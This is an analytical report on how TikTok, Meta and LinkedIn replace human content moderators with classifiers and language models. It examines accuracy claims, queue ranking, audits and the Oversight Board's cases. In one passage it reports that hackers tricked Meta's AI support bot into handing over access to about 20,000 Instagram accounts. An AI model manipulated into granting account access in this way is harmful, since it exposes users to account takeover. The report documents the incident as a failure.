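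The argument about distressing material is also reasonable, because if software reliably removes the most graphic videos, nobody has to watch them first. Moderators heard this argument while they were helping to train their replacement. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok in London from 2022 to 2025, described the training in LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'*. People and software judged the same footage, and the team compared their decisions every week. Ouazar said that the software was improving "but very slowly", and that the team always said it wasn't ready.

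Ouazar describes software that misses context, confusing a pen in someone's mouth with a cigarette or failing to distinguish a cook holding a knife from an attacker. TRT Haber reports similar complaints from current staff. A gun-detection model reacted to hands shaped like a gun, and a blood-detection model reacted to stains on a wall. Staff also said the software failed to interpret rule-breaking comments written in emoji. The gun and blood errors lead to wrongful flags or removals, and the emoji errors lead to missed violations.

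TikTok disputes part of this. At its Singapore centre, it demonstrates software that combines several signals, such as a cigarette and the position of a hand. Both accounts could be true, since software can handle a demonstration and still fail on many real videos. People who have lost their jobs to software also have a reason to remember its failures, and staff examples show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

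TikTok penalised videos that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had made to teach people about misinformation, apparently because the system reacted to keywords or themes without accounting for the videos' purpose. The charity challenged the decision and was "relieved at the outcome".

In August 2026, a well-known US blogger harmed himself on a TikTok livestream, which stayed up for around 15 minutes while viewers reported it thousands of times. A TikTok spokesperson said software flagged the stream within minutes and sent it to a moderator, who got an error message when trying to take it down. If that is right, the software and the moderator both identified the violation but the takedown tool failed, which doesn't fully fit either side's account.

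Three weeks later, LBC reported that hundreds of copies were still circulating. Ouazar flagged one and was told an hour later that it broke no rules. This is harder to excuse, because copies of a known video should be among the easiest cases for software.

### What TikTok told Parliament

In October 2025 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of British unions, and online safety campaigners asked MPs to investigate the London cuts. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, then asked TikTok what the threatened jobs contributed to moderation and whether the company had assessed the risks to users. LBC reported the committee's view that greater use of AI "directly contradicts" TikTok's earlier emphasis on human moderators.

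Law replied on 7 November that the evidence suggested the changes would make moderation faster and more effective, "through the use of AI, third parties and specialist teams". But TikTok shared neither its data nor its risk assessment, according to MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025). Onwurah said the company had "come up empty", Nation.Cymru reported.

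At the hearing in March 2026, Onwurah asked whether there was more or less misinformation on TikTok than a year before. Law offered removal rates and promised to write with details. When Meta's representative answered a similar question by saying that the company had become better at finding misinformation, Onwurah objected: "I am asking how much is actually on your platform."

TikTok didn't answer that question in its letter of 10 April either. It said it had removed about 2.8 million videos for misinformation in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.3 million a year earlier. The increase could reflect better detection, more misinformation or both, and TikTok concedes that removals can rise or fall for many reasons. It also reported that "violative videos as a percentage of total published videos" fell from 0.7% to 0.5%, but that figure is the share of uploads that TikTok removed, so it excludes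 violations that TikTok missed.

A member of the House of Lords raised the cuts with the government, according to Parallel Parliament's *TikTok*. In response, the government pointed to the UK's Online Safety Act and the enforcement powers of the regulator Ofcom, but did not say whether users were less safe.

### What an automated share does not measure

The automated share is the number of automatic removals divided by all removals. It can rise because software makes more removals or because people make fewer, so a platform that dismissed all its moderators would report 100% even if it left its software unchanged.

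Software's share of removals rose from 87.0% to 96.7% in early 2026, while other removals fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million. That fall alone would have raised the share to 96.2% if software had removed the same 152.6 million videos as in the previous quarter. Software actually removed 25 million more. It may have taken over many cases that people used to handle, or it may have removed different videos while those cases stayed online, and TikTok's totals fit both explanations.

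Removals also fell relative to uploads as automation grew. Judging by the percentages in the table, users uploaded roughly 29 billion videos in July to September 2025. TikTok reported 42.2 billion uploads for April to June 2026, yet it removed 16 million fewer videos in that quarter than in the earlier one. Uploads may have contained fewer violations, or TikTok may have missed more of them.

The share is an equally poor measure of how hard the remaining human work is. An obvious copy of a banned video counts the same as a threat that only a native speaker would recognise. The share also excludes every video that a moderator checks and rightly leaves up. As on the hypothetical platform described earlier, software can make most removals while people still judge most flags.

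The automated share of removals can also vary widely by country. In the first quarter of 2026, automation accounted for about 87% of removals in South Korea and 96.7% worldwide, so the share removed by other means was about four times as large in South Korea. This could be because the software is worse at Korean or because Korean moderators find more violations.

The published 97.6% accuracy rate measures only precision, the share of automated removals that were correct. Even if the rate is right, about 2.5 million of the 105 million automated decisions in the EU over six months were wrong. The rate may also be too high, because TikTok's first EU report judged the accuracy of automation by the outcomes of users' appeals. If the company still does this, it counts every wrongful removal that nobody appeals as correct.

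TikTok (2026) reinstated fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide and has cited this as evidence of accuracy. As at YouTube, the share reinstated is only a minimum error rate. It fell to 3.3% in the second quarter of 2026, which could reflect fewer mistakes, fewer appeals or stricter decisions on appeals.

An audit of what stays online would come closest to settling the dispute. TikTok would estimate a violative view rate for each language from a random sample, as YouTube does. Experienced reviewers would check the sample without seeing the software's scores, and they would have to apply the same rules and standards before and after the cuts. If only some language teams lost moderators, TikTok could also compare them with the others to help separate the effect of the cuts from changes in what people upload. A second random sample, of automatic removals, would show whether TikTok was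 keeping violations down by deleting more harmless videos.

Such an audit would be affordable. To reliably detect a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% of views, it would need about 86,000 views per language in each period. A speaker in the House of Lords said that one London moderator had described a daily workload of 1,200 videos. At that pace, each sample would take one person 72 working days, though a careful audit would go more slowly and need several reviewers for doubtful cases. Weighted sampling like Pinterest's would reduce the work. TikTok may already have some of the data from the weekly comparisons that Ouazar described, which could show what people caught and the software missed.

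## Language models replacing human review at Meta

TikTok's automated share counts videos that software removes before any moderator sees them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is also automating a later stage by giving LLMs the cases that its older software used to pass to people. By June 2026, LLMs were reportedly handling about half of that work. Meta says the models make fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but it has published very little about how it tested them.

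### The older arrangement

Before the change, classifiers (models trained to recognise particular kinds of violation) removed the clear cases, and people reviewed the rest. Meta prioritised posts for reviewers by severity (how likely a post was to lead to harm, online or offline), virality (how quickly people were sharing it) and the likelihood of a violation.

These factors can conflict. A death threat that only ten people have seen, for example, is severe but not viral. Meta doesn't give weights for the factors in its description, but says it adopted them because reviewers had been spending the vast majority of their time on posts that users reported, too many of which were harmless or only mildly objectionable. Ranking posts by likely harm was probably a better use of the same staff, but it meant that a user who reported a post had no assurance that anyone would look at it.

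Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures OSB 1* (2024) describes a case in which a user reported an AI-generated nude image of an Indian public figure. Meta closed the appeal automatically because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, later overturned the decision to leave the image up.

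### Extra review for prominent accounts

Some users' posts get much more human review. Under a programme called cross-check, Meta keeps a list of accounts that get extra review. If Meta identifies a post from one of these accounts as a violation, the post stays up until people have reviewed it further. Meta removes most other users' violating posts immediately. In late 2021, it extended the programme to some posts that it selects for their content, whoever wrote them.

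The case for a second look is reasonable. Meta told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million daily mistakes. Under Elkan's rule, a platform should be slower to remove a post when a wrongful removal would do more damage. But Meta seems to have been concerned largely with commercial damage. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a 2019 internal review that found favouritism towards listed users was widespread and "not publicly defensible".

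After the *Wall Street Journal* disclosed the programme, Meta (2021) asked the Board how to improve it. In its opinion, published in December 2022, the Board found that Meta chose protected users largely according to its business interests, and that journalists and civil society groups had no clear way onto the list. A decision on a listed user's post took more than five days on average, so posts that Meta had already identified as violations stayed up while attracting the most views. The programme also had a backlog because it could select more posts than its reviewers could handle.

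The Board also found that Meta had not shown that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Cross-check added a slow and expensive layer of human review, and Meta gave the Board no evidence that it improved decisions.

Meta agreed to separate business accounts from those listed on human rights grounds "wherever possible". It refused to let users apply for protection, arguing that bad actors would exploit the process. Cross-check reviewers could apply exceptions and context-dependent rules that were rarely applied to ordinary users' posts. Meta said it limited such decisions to smaller groups of reviewers because quality and consistency suffered when larger groups made them. This helps to explain the later interest in LLMs, since an LLM that handled context reliably could give everyone something closer to the review that prominent users get.

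### Giving the queue to LLMs

Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (December 2025) that it would move to LLMs over the next few years and reduce human review wherever the models could do the work. In one test, an LLM had detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than the company's existing combination of software and reviewers.

Meta (2026) made a fuller announcement on 19 March 2026. It promised to deploy the new systems once they consistently performed better than its current methods, and to rely less on the outside vendors that supply many of its human moderators. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of these vendors. The announcement included results from early tests, which the table presents with some of the information needed to judge them.

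| Task | Result that Meta reported | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the theft of login details | Found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many attempts it missed, and how many harmless messages it flagged |
| Finding fake celebrity accounts | Cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80% | How many parody or fan accounts it removed |
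| Finding adult sexual solicitation | Caught twice as much as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes | How many posts the test covered, and in which languages |
| Finding fraudulent adverts | Cut views of adverts with scams and other serious violations by 7% | How long the test ran, and how many genuine adverts it blocked |

The celebrity result is perhaps the most persuasive, because the reports came from users rather than from Meta's own labels. The other results are also plausible, because fraud often leaves traces that a reviewer can't easily combine. In another of Meta's examples, someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looked harmless by itself, but the system detected a takeover.

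These tasks require little judgment of satire, bullying or political speech. In a 2024 description of its review teams, Meta said that people tended to make better decisions than technology on nuanced, novel and complex content. The March announcement says the new systems understand slang, emoji and niche subcultures, but gives no error rates for posts whose meaning depends on them.

Meta says its systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. The Oversight Board's co-chairs wrote in their response that the systems covered 98% of the languages that people online speak. That would be a far larger achievement, because most internet users speak a small minority of the world's languages. Language coverage also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model can produce decisions in a language it handles poorly.

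People still write Meta's rules, evaluate the models and handle what the company considers the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people will make the final decision on those account appeals. It says that users can still appeal the removal of a single post, but does not say that a person will read the appeal.

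In June, the *Financial Times* reported that LLMs had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise online's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta expected them to handle nine in ten requests for certain types of content by the end of the year. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, LLMs replaced the first 50% in 2025. If that date is right, much of the change came before the March announcement, which described early tests and a rollout over several years.

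Some coverage presented the 90% as a share of jobs, including the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, although the article itself is about review tasks. The share of tasks automated can differ greatly from the share of jobs cut. The hypothetical platform described earlier needed 273 reviewers for a queue of 114,500 posts. If an LLM took 90% of the queue and the remaining posts still needed a minute each, the platform would need 28 reviewers. If the remaining posts were the hard ones and took five minutes each, it would need 137, about half of its original staff.

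People inside Meta told the *Financial Times* that the main motive was to help pay for the company's investment in AI, and that the change would save billions of dollars. Meta denied this and said the models did better work.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta says that in internal tests its models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more real violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that no published account explains how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included, and that nobody outside the company has verified the results.

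The conclusion could reverse depending on how errors are defined. Suppose a batch of posts contains 1,000 violations, and human reviewers find 800 of them and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. A model that finds 10% more violations would find 880, but the estimate of how many harmless posts it removes depends on what "mistakes" means.

| | Violations found | Harmless posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
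|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 800 | 100 | 11.1% |
| Model, if mistakes are wrongful removals | 880 | 87 | 9.0% |
| Model, if mistakes are the share of removals that are wrong | 880 | 94 | 9.7% |
| Model, if mistakes are wrongful removals plus missed violations | 880 | 141 | 13.8% |

In the last row, the human reviewers make 100 wrongful removals and miss 200 violations, for a total of 300 errors. The model makes 13% fewer errors, or 261. It misses only 120 violations, so the other 141 errors are wrongful removals, 41% more than the reviewers made. Meta's statement refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which fits the middle rows better, but the company could easily clarify which meaning it intends.

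An average can also hide a group of users for whom the model is worse. Suppose people make mistakes on 5% of posts in every language, and the model makes mistakes on 4.35% of posts overall, which is 13% fewer. If nine in ten posts are in languages where the model's error rate is 4%, its error rate on the rest must be 7.5%. Speakers of those other languages would see 50% more mistakes than before, even though the model makes 13% fewer overall. The same could happen with satire or reports from a war zone if they make up a small part of the test.

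Meta says it will move to "AI-first enforcement" only when a model has consistently beaten its existing systems in all of its tests, which is stricter than requiring a better average result. If Meta follows that standard, its tests should already include results by language and type of violation, and it could publish those results without revealing much that would help people evade its content rules.

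It is also unclear which reviewers the models outperform. Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers' decisions serve as the correct answers, the 13% probably means that the model agrees with them more often than ordinary reviewers do. That would be useful, but it would measure how closely the model follows Meta's reading of its rules, including any errors the experienced reviewers share.

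The human labels treated as correct answers can change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the estimated share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rising by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase in this measure, one of its main safety measures, to better reviewer training and changes in the review process, which affected how people labelled the samples. A 13% difference between models and people is small by comparison, so it would be useful to know whether the same reviewers judged both using the same instructions.

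The figures may also describe a system that Meta has stopped using. Meta had reportedly relied on Google's Gemini for moderation, but by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The 13% and 10% figures were already in the June coverage, and Meta repeated them in November, attributing them to "the latest tests". Either new tests produced identical results, or the latest tests were at least five months old.

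If the claim is true in its most natural sense, the gain is modest. Meta estimated in late 2025 that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. If about 10 in every 100 removals are wrong, a 13% reduction in errors would bring that to 8.7. Those estimates cover all removals, including the many that older software made alone, so improving only human reviewers' decisions would reduce the total error rate by less.

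Software mistakes also cluster, because a model that misapplies a rule can do so on every similar post on the platform, while a reviewer who misunderstands the rule may misjudge a few hundred posts in a shift. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. It didn't say whether LLMs were involved, but a fault in one widely used model could cause a similar spike, which would barely change an average taken over many months.

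### Where new human decisions will come from

The training data for Meta's moderation models included decisions that reviewers had made on appeals, according to heise online. Meta also trained its technology on reviewers' everyday decisions, so if LLMs take over 90% of that work, Meta will lose most of its new training examples.

New kinds of violation may be less of a problem for an LLM than for a classifier, which needs many labelled examples before it can recognise them. In principle, an LLM can read a revised policy and apply it the same day. But someone still has to notice that a harmless phrase has become a code word for a drug, or that the model is misreading a new joke. Meta says its experts will continue to train and evaluate the models, but does not say how many posts they will judge.

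The decisions that humans still make will be an unrepresentative sample of Meta's moderation decisions. Appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police involve serious accusations, so a model would learn little from them about everyday insults or satire. Appeals against removals can't reveal violations that the model left up. User reports could reveal them, but not if software closes the reports without human review. If Meta then trained its models on their own past decisions, it would risk preserving their mistakes.

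A random audit sample would avoid most of these problems. Meta already estimates how common violations are by having people label samples of what users see. In March 2026, however, it said it was starting to use AI for that measurement too. That can work if people regularly check the AI's labels, as they do at Pinterest. Without such checks, a model that missed the same kinds of violations as the enforcement system would leave them out of the estimate.

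Meta also ended a major data-labelling contract in February 2026, which left more than 1,000 annotators in Kenya without work, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Annotators label data for many kinds of AI, so this is only weak evidence about how Meta moderates content.

### What staff told the Guardian

On 25 November 2026 the *Guardian* published interviews with Meta employees who said the change was going badly. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes one who called it "really a mess". This employee had tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Staff described "skeleton teams" at two-thirds or even half their former size. Infobae gives the lower figure as a third, so the size of the cuts is uncertain.

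The employees said the models often misread context, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said users who were wrongly treated now found it much harder to reach anyone who could help, even if they knew someone at the company. The *Financial Times* had heard similar complaints in June from sources who said that the models removed or hid harmless posts, that Meta was moving too quickly, and that it lacked good enough measures of how the models performed. Meta rejected this criticism.

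These accounts, like those of TikTok's former moderators, don't show how common the failures are. But the complaints about language and context are compatible with Meta's figures, because an average would hide such failures.

Meta told the *Guardian* that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and that any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are "baseless". That denial addresses bias, whereas the employees' main complaint, as Harrison Dupré reports it, was about errors. Meta also repeated the 13% and 10% figures and said that people can appeal, but did not say whether a person reads the appeals.

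Outside data are consistent with the staff accounts, but they are weak evidence. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026 and 210 in all of 2025, an almost fivefold increase in the monthly rate. The group counts only cases it could document, so part of the rise could come from more people hearing about the group, and Infobae notes that the cases don't prove that AI caused the suspensions. Across all platforms, users reported appealing in 296 cases, and the group documented a response in only 98 of them. It is unknown whether a person wrote any of the responses.

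Meta has also automated much of its user support. An AI assistant on Facebook can explain why a post was removed and show the user how to appeal, usually responding in under five seconds. That may be an improvement for someone who previously got no answer. But Hutchinson reported that hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot into giving them access.

The job cuts went well beyond moderation. A Reuters investigation, published in Hong Kong's The Standard as *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), found that executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May 2026 and cancelled planning for a second round in November. By then, internal data suggested that AI agents weren't delivering the productivity gains the company had hoped for. The 60% scenarios suggest that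 Meta made some of its staffing plans before it knew how well the technology would work. Meta declined to say which units those scenarios covered, so they don't show how many moderators it planned to cut.

### The Oversight Board's response

The Board welcomed the March announcement, with conditions. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that LLMs could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare people from viewing the worst material. They also warned that such models still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and that their safeguards might not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. In June the Board also recommended that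 Meta explain more clearly why it disables accounts and make appeals more effective, with human review of difficult cases.

Meta automatically closed both a user's report of an altered video and the appeal that followed, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*. Someone had altered a television interview with a young woman who campaigned on women's health, so that she appeared to give advice about eating while consuming junk food. On 17 September, the Oversight Board overturned the decision to leave the video up.

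A human reviewer might not have removed the video. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) says the company had concluded that the video broke no rule, because its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" did not cover false portrayals of what a person had done. But Engadget reports that Meta removed the video for bullying after the Board became involved. If Meta could reach both decisions under its own rules, this was the kind of nuanced case that it says it reserves for people.

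A second case decided that day involved a fake video of a Scottish councillor making offensive remarks about refugees. The Oversight Board found that the video contained hate speech and that Meta should remove it (*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, 2026). Meta said it had left the video up partly because none of its "trusted partner" organisations had flagged it, so ordinary users' reports evidently carried less weight.

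It isn't clear from Engadget's account whether an LLM judged the campaigner's case or the case expired, as the 2024 appeal did after 48 hours. The answer affects how strictly the models should be tested. A model that replaces a reviewer who would have read the report should do at least as well as that reviewer, including on unusual cases. Meta compares its models with people, but some of the Board's cases had received no human review. Where reports would otherwise expire unread, a model that reads every one is an improvement even if it is somewhat less accurate than a person.

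The Oversight Board opened a wider study of LLM moderation on 1 October. According to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the study will draw on early access to Meta's new system, and the Board has asked the public how platforms should audit such systems and decide which cases to pass to people. The Board's access is confidential, so it may learn Meta's unpublished error rates but be unable to publish them.

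Meta won't have to follow the resulting guidance. The Board's decisions on individual cases bind the company, but its policy recommendations don't, according to The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes* (2026). Meta says it has committed to 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That 80% includes recommendations it agreed only to explore.

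## Ordering the review queue at LinkedIn

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, uses software to decide whether and when a reviewer sees a flagged item. In 2023 the company described a system that ranks its review queue by how likely each item is to break the rules. Ranking can greatly shorten the average time a violation stays up. But some items wait longer than before, and when there are too few reviewers, they may never reach the lowest-ranked ones.

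### Three layers

LinkedIn's help page *How LinkedIn handles abusive content* describes three layers of moderation. In the first, when a member posts something, models try to filter out violations within 300 milliseconds, before anyone except the author can see them. People check a sample of the filtered posts to measure the filter's precision. In the second, models flag possible violations for a reviewer when their confidence is too low to remove the post. In the third, members report posts they think break the rules.

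The help page says that reported posts go to reviewers. LinkedIn's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) adds that software resolves some reports without human review. People handle reports of terrorist content and any case in which the software's confidence falls below a set threshold. Software alone may therefore decide a member's harassment report.

This layer also fails if members can't find the right form or give up on it. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened investigations into whether LinkedIn and TikTok make it easy to report illegal content, and whether their designs mislead people into not reporting it.

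### From arrival order to ranking

Before the change, LinkedIn's reviewers took items in the order they arrived. Search Engine Journal's *New AI Framework Powers LinkedIn’s Content Moderation* puts the volume at hundreds of thousands of items a week. It quotes the company as saying that reviewers spent much of their time on harmless items and that violations had to wait when many harmless items were ahead of them.

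The new system scored each item with XGBoost, a widely used program for building gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about an item. The program builds the trees one after another, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones, and their combined output is the score. Items with high scores moved to the front of the queue, ahead of those with low scores. The system initially covered feed posts and comments.

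LinkedIn trained the models on a representative sample of reviewers' past decisions and tested them on decisions from a different period. Testing on later data is stricter than testing on held-back items from the same weeks, because spammers change their methods and a model may have learned only last month's wording. Social Media Today quotes LinkedIn's rule for choosing the final model as "the highest recall at extremely high precision". This means LinkedIn picked the version that found the most violations among those whose positive decisions were almost always right.

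This rule suits automatic decisions better than ranking, because a model can identify the surest cases very well and still rank the doubtful ones poorly.

LinkedIn reported that the software could decide about 10% of queued items, or tens of thousands a week, without a reviewer, and that the average time to catch a violation fell by about 60%.

### How long a violation waits

Suppose a queue holds 1,000 items, 50 of them violations, and reviewers clear 100 an hour, so the whole queue takes ten hours. If they review items in the order they arrived, the violations are spread evenly through the queue, and a violation waits five hours on average.

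Now suppose a model ranks the items and puts 40 of the 50 violations in the first 100. Those 40 wait half an hour on average. The other 10 are scattered through the remaining 900 items, which reviewers reach between the first hour and the tenth, so they wait about 5.5 hours. The average for all 50 is

(40 × 0.5 + 10 × 5.5) ÷ 50 = 1.5 hours

| Order of review | Average wait for a violation | Longest possible wait |
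|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Ranked, with 35 violations in the first 100 | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Ranked, with 40 violations in the first 100 | 1.5 hours | 10 hours |
| Ranked perfectly | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

LinkedIn's 60% improvement matches the row with 35 violations, so a gain of that size doesn't require an especially good model. But violations that the model ranks low wait slightly longer for review than before, and these may be the ones with unusual wording or in a less common language.

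The possible gain also depends on how much of the queue is harmless. In a fixed batch, perfect ranking cuts the average wait for violations by the share of items that are harmless, which is 95% in this example but would be only 50% if half the items were violations. If LinkedIn's queue behaved like a fixed batch and ranking alone produced the 60% reduction, at least 60% of the items must have been harmless.

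In a real queue, new items keep arriving. Suppose 110 arrive every hour, reviewers still clear 100, and the model ranks a tenth of the items high. Reviewers can check all 11 high-ranked items and 89 of the 99 others, which leaves 10 an hour, or 240 a day, unchecked. If about 1.1% of low-ranked items are violations, as in the example above, the backlog grows by nearly three violations a day, and reviewers may never reach the lowest-ranked ones.

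If reviewers took items in arrival order, the same shortage would add 2.4 hours a day to the wait for every item, and managers would soon notice. With ranking, the average time to catch a violation could still look excellent, because the average leaves out violations that nobody catches. LinkedIn's 60% has the same weakness and would be more informative alongside the number of items that reviewers never reached.

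Automatically deciding just 10% of items would end the shortage here. Reviewers would need to handle only 99 of the 110 new items, one fewer than they can clear, so the queue would stop growing until the next surge in posts.

Platforms can also give low-ranked items a better chance of review by moving them up the longer they wait, or by reserving some reviews for items drawn at random. Random reviews would also keep the training data representative. If low-ranked items are rarely reviewed, the data will include few examples of items the model ranked too low.

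Ranking by probability also puts a near-certain piece of spam ahead of a post that has a 30% chance of being a serious threat, a drawback that the waiting times don't reflect. Meta ranks posts by severity and virality as well as probability.

### "A typical human reviewer"

LinkedIn said that its automatic decisions met a standard of precision "better than the performance of a typical human reviewer". It trained the models on past reviewers' decisions and tested them on more of those decisions, so the answers it treated as correct when it measured precision may just have been other reviewers' decisions.

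Suppose each reviewer is right 95% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two reviewers will agree on 90.5% of items, because both are right on 90.25% and both are wrong on 0.25%. A model that never made a mistake would agree with a reviewer only 95% of the time, and the reviewer's errors would be counted as the model's. Any model that scored above 90.5% would appear to beat a typical reviewer.

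This kind of test makes good models look worse than they are, but it also hides errors that reviewers share. Meta's comparison with its experienced reviewers may hide them too. LinkedIn told California that it periodically retrains its system to reflect changes in reviewers' decisions, but this doesn't solve the problem, because it keeps the model close to current practice whether or not that practice is right.

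An earlier LinkedIn model had even less reliable reference labels. VentureBeat's *LinkedIn is using AI to spot and remove inappropriate user accounts* (2020) describes a profile classifier that replaced a list of banned words and phrases. Its training labels came partly from that list, so the model could have learned some of the list's mistakes as correct answers.

The claim could still be true. A model trained on thousands of decisions can average out individual reviewers' mistakes, much as a panel does. If three reviewers each had the same 95% accuracy and made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right 99.3% of the time. That vote would also be a better reference answer, though it wouldn't remove errors that all three share.

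LinkedIn's comparison may also favor the software, which decides only the tenth of the queue about which it is most confident. People probably find many of those items easy too. If reviewers were right on 99.5% of that tenth and 94% of the rest, they would be right on about 94.6% overall. Software that was right on 98% of the same tenth would beat that overall figure but make four times as many mistakes as the reviewers would on those items. A fair test would give reviewers and software the same items and have a separate panel decide the correct answers.

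### What the EU reports add

According to Trujillo and colleagues, LinkedIn reported 99% accuracy, 98% precision and 87% recall for its automated moderation in the second half of 2025. These figures imply that about 7% of the items were violations, though because of rounding the share could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 10%. At the 7% estimate, a batch of 1,000 items would contain about 68 violations, of which the software would flag 59 and miss nine. It would also wrongly flag one harmless item.

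These figures are more believable than YouTube's 0.15% recall, but they have the same problem with reference answers as the 2023 claim. They may also barely reflect errors in the hardest decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published LinkedIn's hate speech moderation report under code of conduct* (2026) gives 11,945 removals for hate speech in the same six months, for which LinkedIn reported 4.01 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. If half of the hate speech removals had been wrong, precision across all those actions would have fallen by only about 0.15 percentage points.

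The number of actions is uncertain. The EU's public database lists about 150,000 actions that LinkedIn took on its own initiative, fewer than one in 25 of those in LinkedIn's report. Spam could explain part of the gap, because the Digital Services Act doesn't require individual notices for deceptive bulk advertising. But spam can't explain why the database lists more actions that followed notices of illegal content than the report does (24,570 compared with 484). The share of own-initiative actions attributed to software is also much larger in the report than in the database, as it is for YouTube.

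LinkedIn's staffing is clearer and, unlike TikTok's, has grown. The company had 1,757 moderators worldwide in the first half of 2025, 52% more than in March 2024, according to Social Media Today (2025). EU users' reports of misinformation rose by 25% from the previous reporting period, and reports of harassment rose by 33% in a year. More reports add work to the queue even if the posts are no worse, so a company can automate more decisions and still need more reviewers.

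LinkedIn's EU report for the first half of 2026 shows 46% more detected inauthentic activity than in the previous six months, according to Social Media Today. Active EU users grew by only 1.4 million, to 56.5 million, which is too little to explain the rise. It could be due to better detection or more fake activity.

### Ranking machine-written posts

Since 2026 LinkedIn has also used models to limit the spread of "AI slop", its term for machine-written posts and comments that add little. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* describes how editors and content managers used detailed definitions to label thousands of posts as generic or original. Several people usually judged each post, which makes the labels more reliable than a single reviewer's past decision. Models then learned from these labels.

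Posts the models flag usually stay up but reach few people outside the author's network. In November LinkedIn extended this approach to comments. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* that new classifiers move suspected AI comments lower in the default "most relevant" order, and that views of such comments fell by more than 20% in tests.

LinkedIn can reasonably limit a post's reach on weaker evidence than it needs to remove one, because limiting reach does less damage. But a post's author may never notice the lost views and therefore not appeal, so appeals would reveal even fewer of the errors than they do for removals.

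LinkedIn says its models correctly identified generic content 94% of the time in early tests. The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update* points out that the company hasn't said how often the models flag legitimate posts. If 30 of every 100 posts are generic, a model could catch 28 of them, or about 94%, and also flag seven of the 70 legitimate ones, so one in five of its 35 flags would be wrong.

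People disagree about how much of LinkedIn is machine-written. Entrepreneur's *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* reports two outside estimates from 2026. Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software, judged 41% of long public posts to be entirely AI-generated, while its competitor Originality.ai found more than moderate AI use in 81% of the posts it checked. The two firms measured different things, and LinkedIn disputes both results without publishing its own. It objects, fairly, that using AI to polish a post doesn't make the post slop, so reviewers have to judge a post's value as well as its origin.

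Some machine-written comments never reach the ranking stage. Globes' *לינקדאין רוצה שהמשתמשים יסתמכו פחות על AI. הרבה פחות* reports that LinkedIn blocks more than 200,000 AI-generated spam comments a day before publication. This amounts to at least 1.4 million a week, probably several times the number of items that entered the whole review queue each week in 2023. In July 2026 LinkedIn also gave members a button for reporting suspected slop, and it plans to tell authors when other people report their posts. These alerts would give some authors a reason to question a drop in views, but authors whose posts were flagged only by software would not receive them.

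## Editors, machine-written copy and reader comments in newsrooms

Platforms mostly use scores to decide which items a person reviews, while news organisations more often decide by type of output. For example, an editor may read every machine translation but no routine earnings reports. This is practical for a newsroom, which publishes far fewer items than a platform and is responsible for all of them, but the few items that are badly wrong get no more review than others of their type. Reader comments are the main exception. They arrive in bulk from outside, so some newsrooms score them.

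### Earnings stories that no editor reads

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency that largely serves local outlets, began automating its reports on company earnings in July 2014. Its staff had been writing about 300 a quarter. According to Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, AP expected software to produce up to 4,400, each 150 to 300 words long. The research firm Zacks supplied the figures, and a program called Wordsmith turned them into text.

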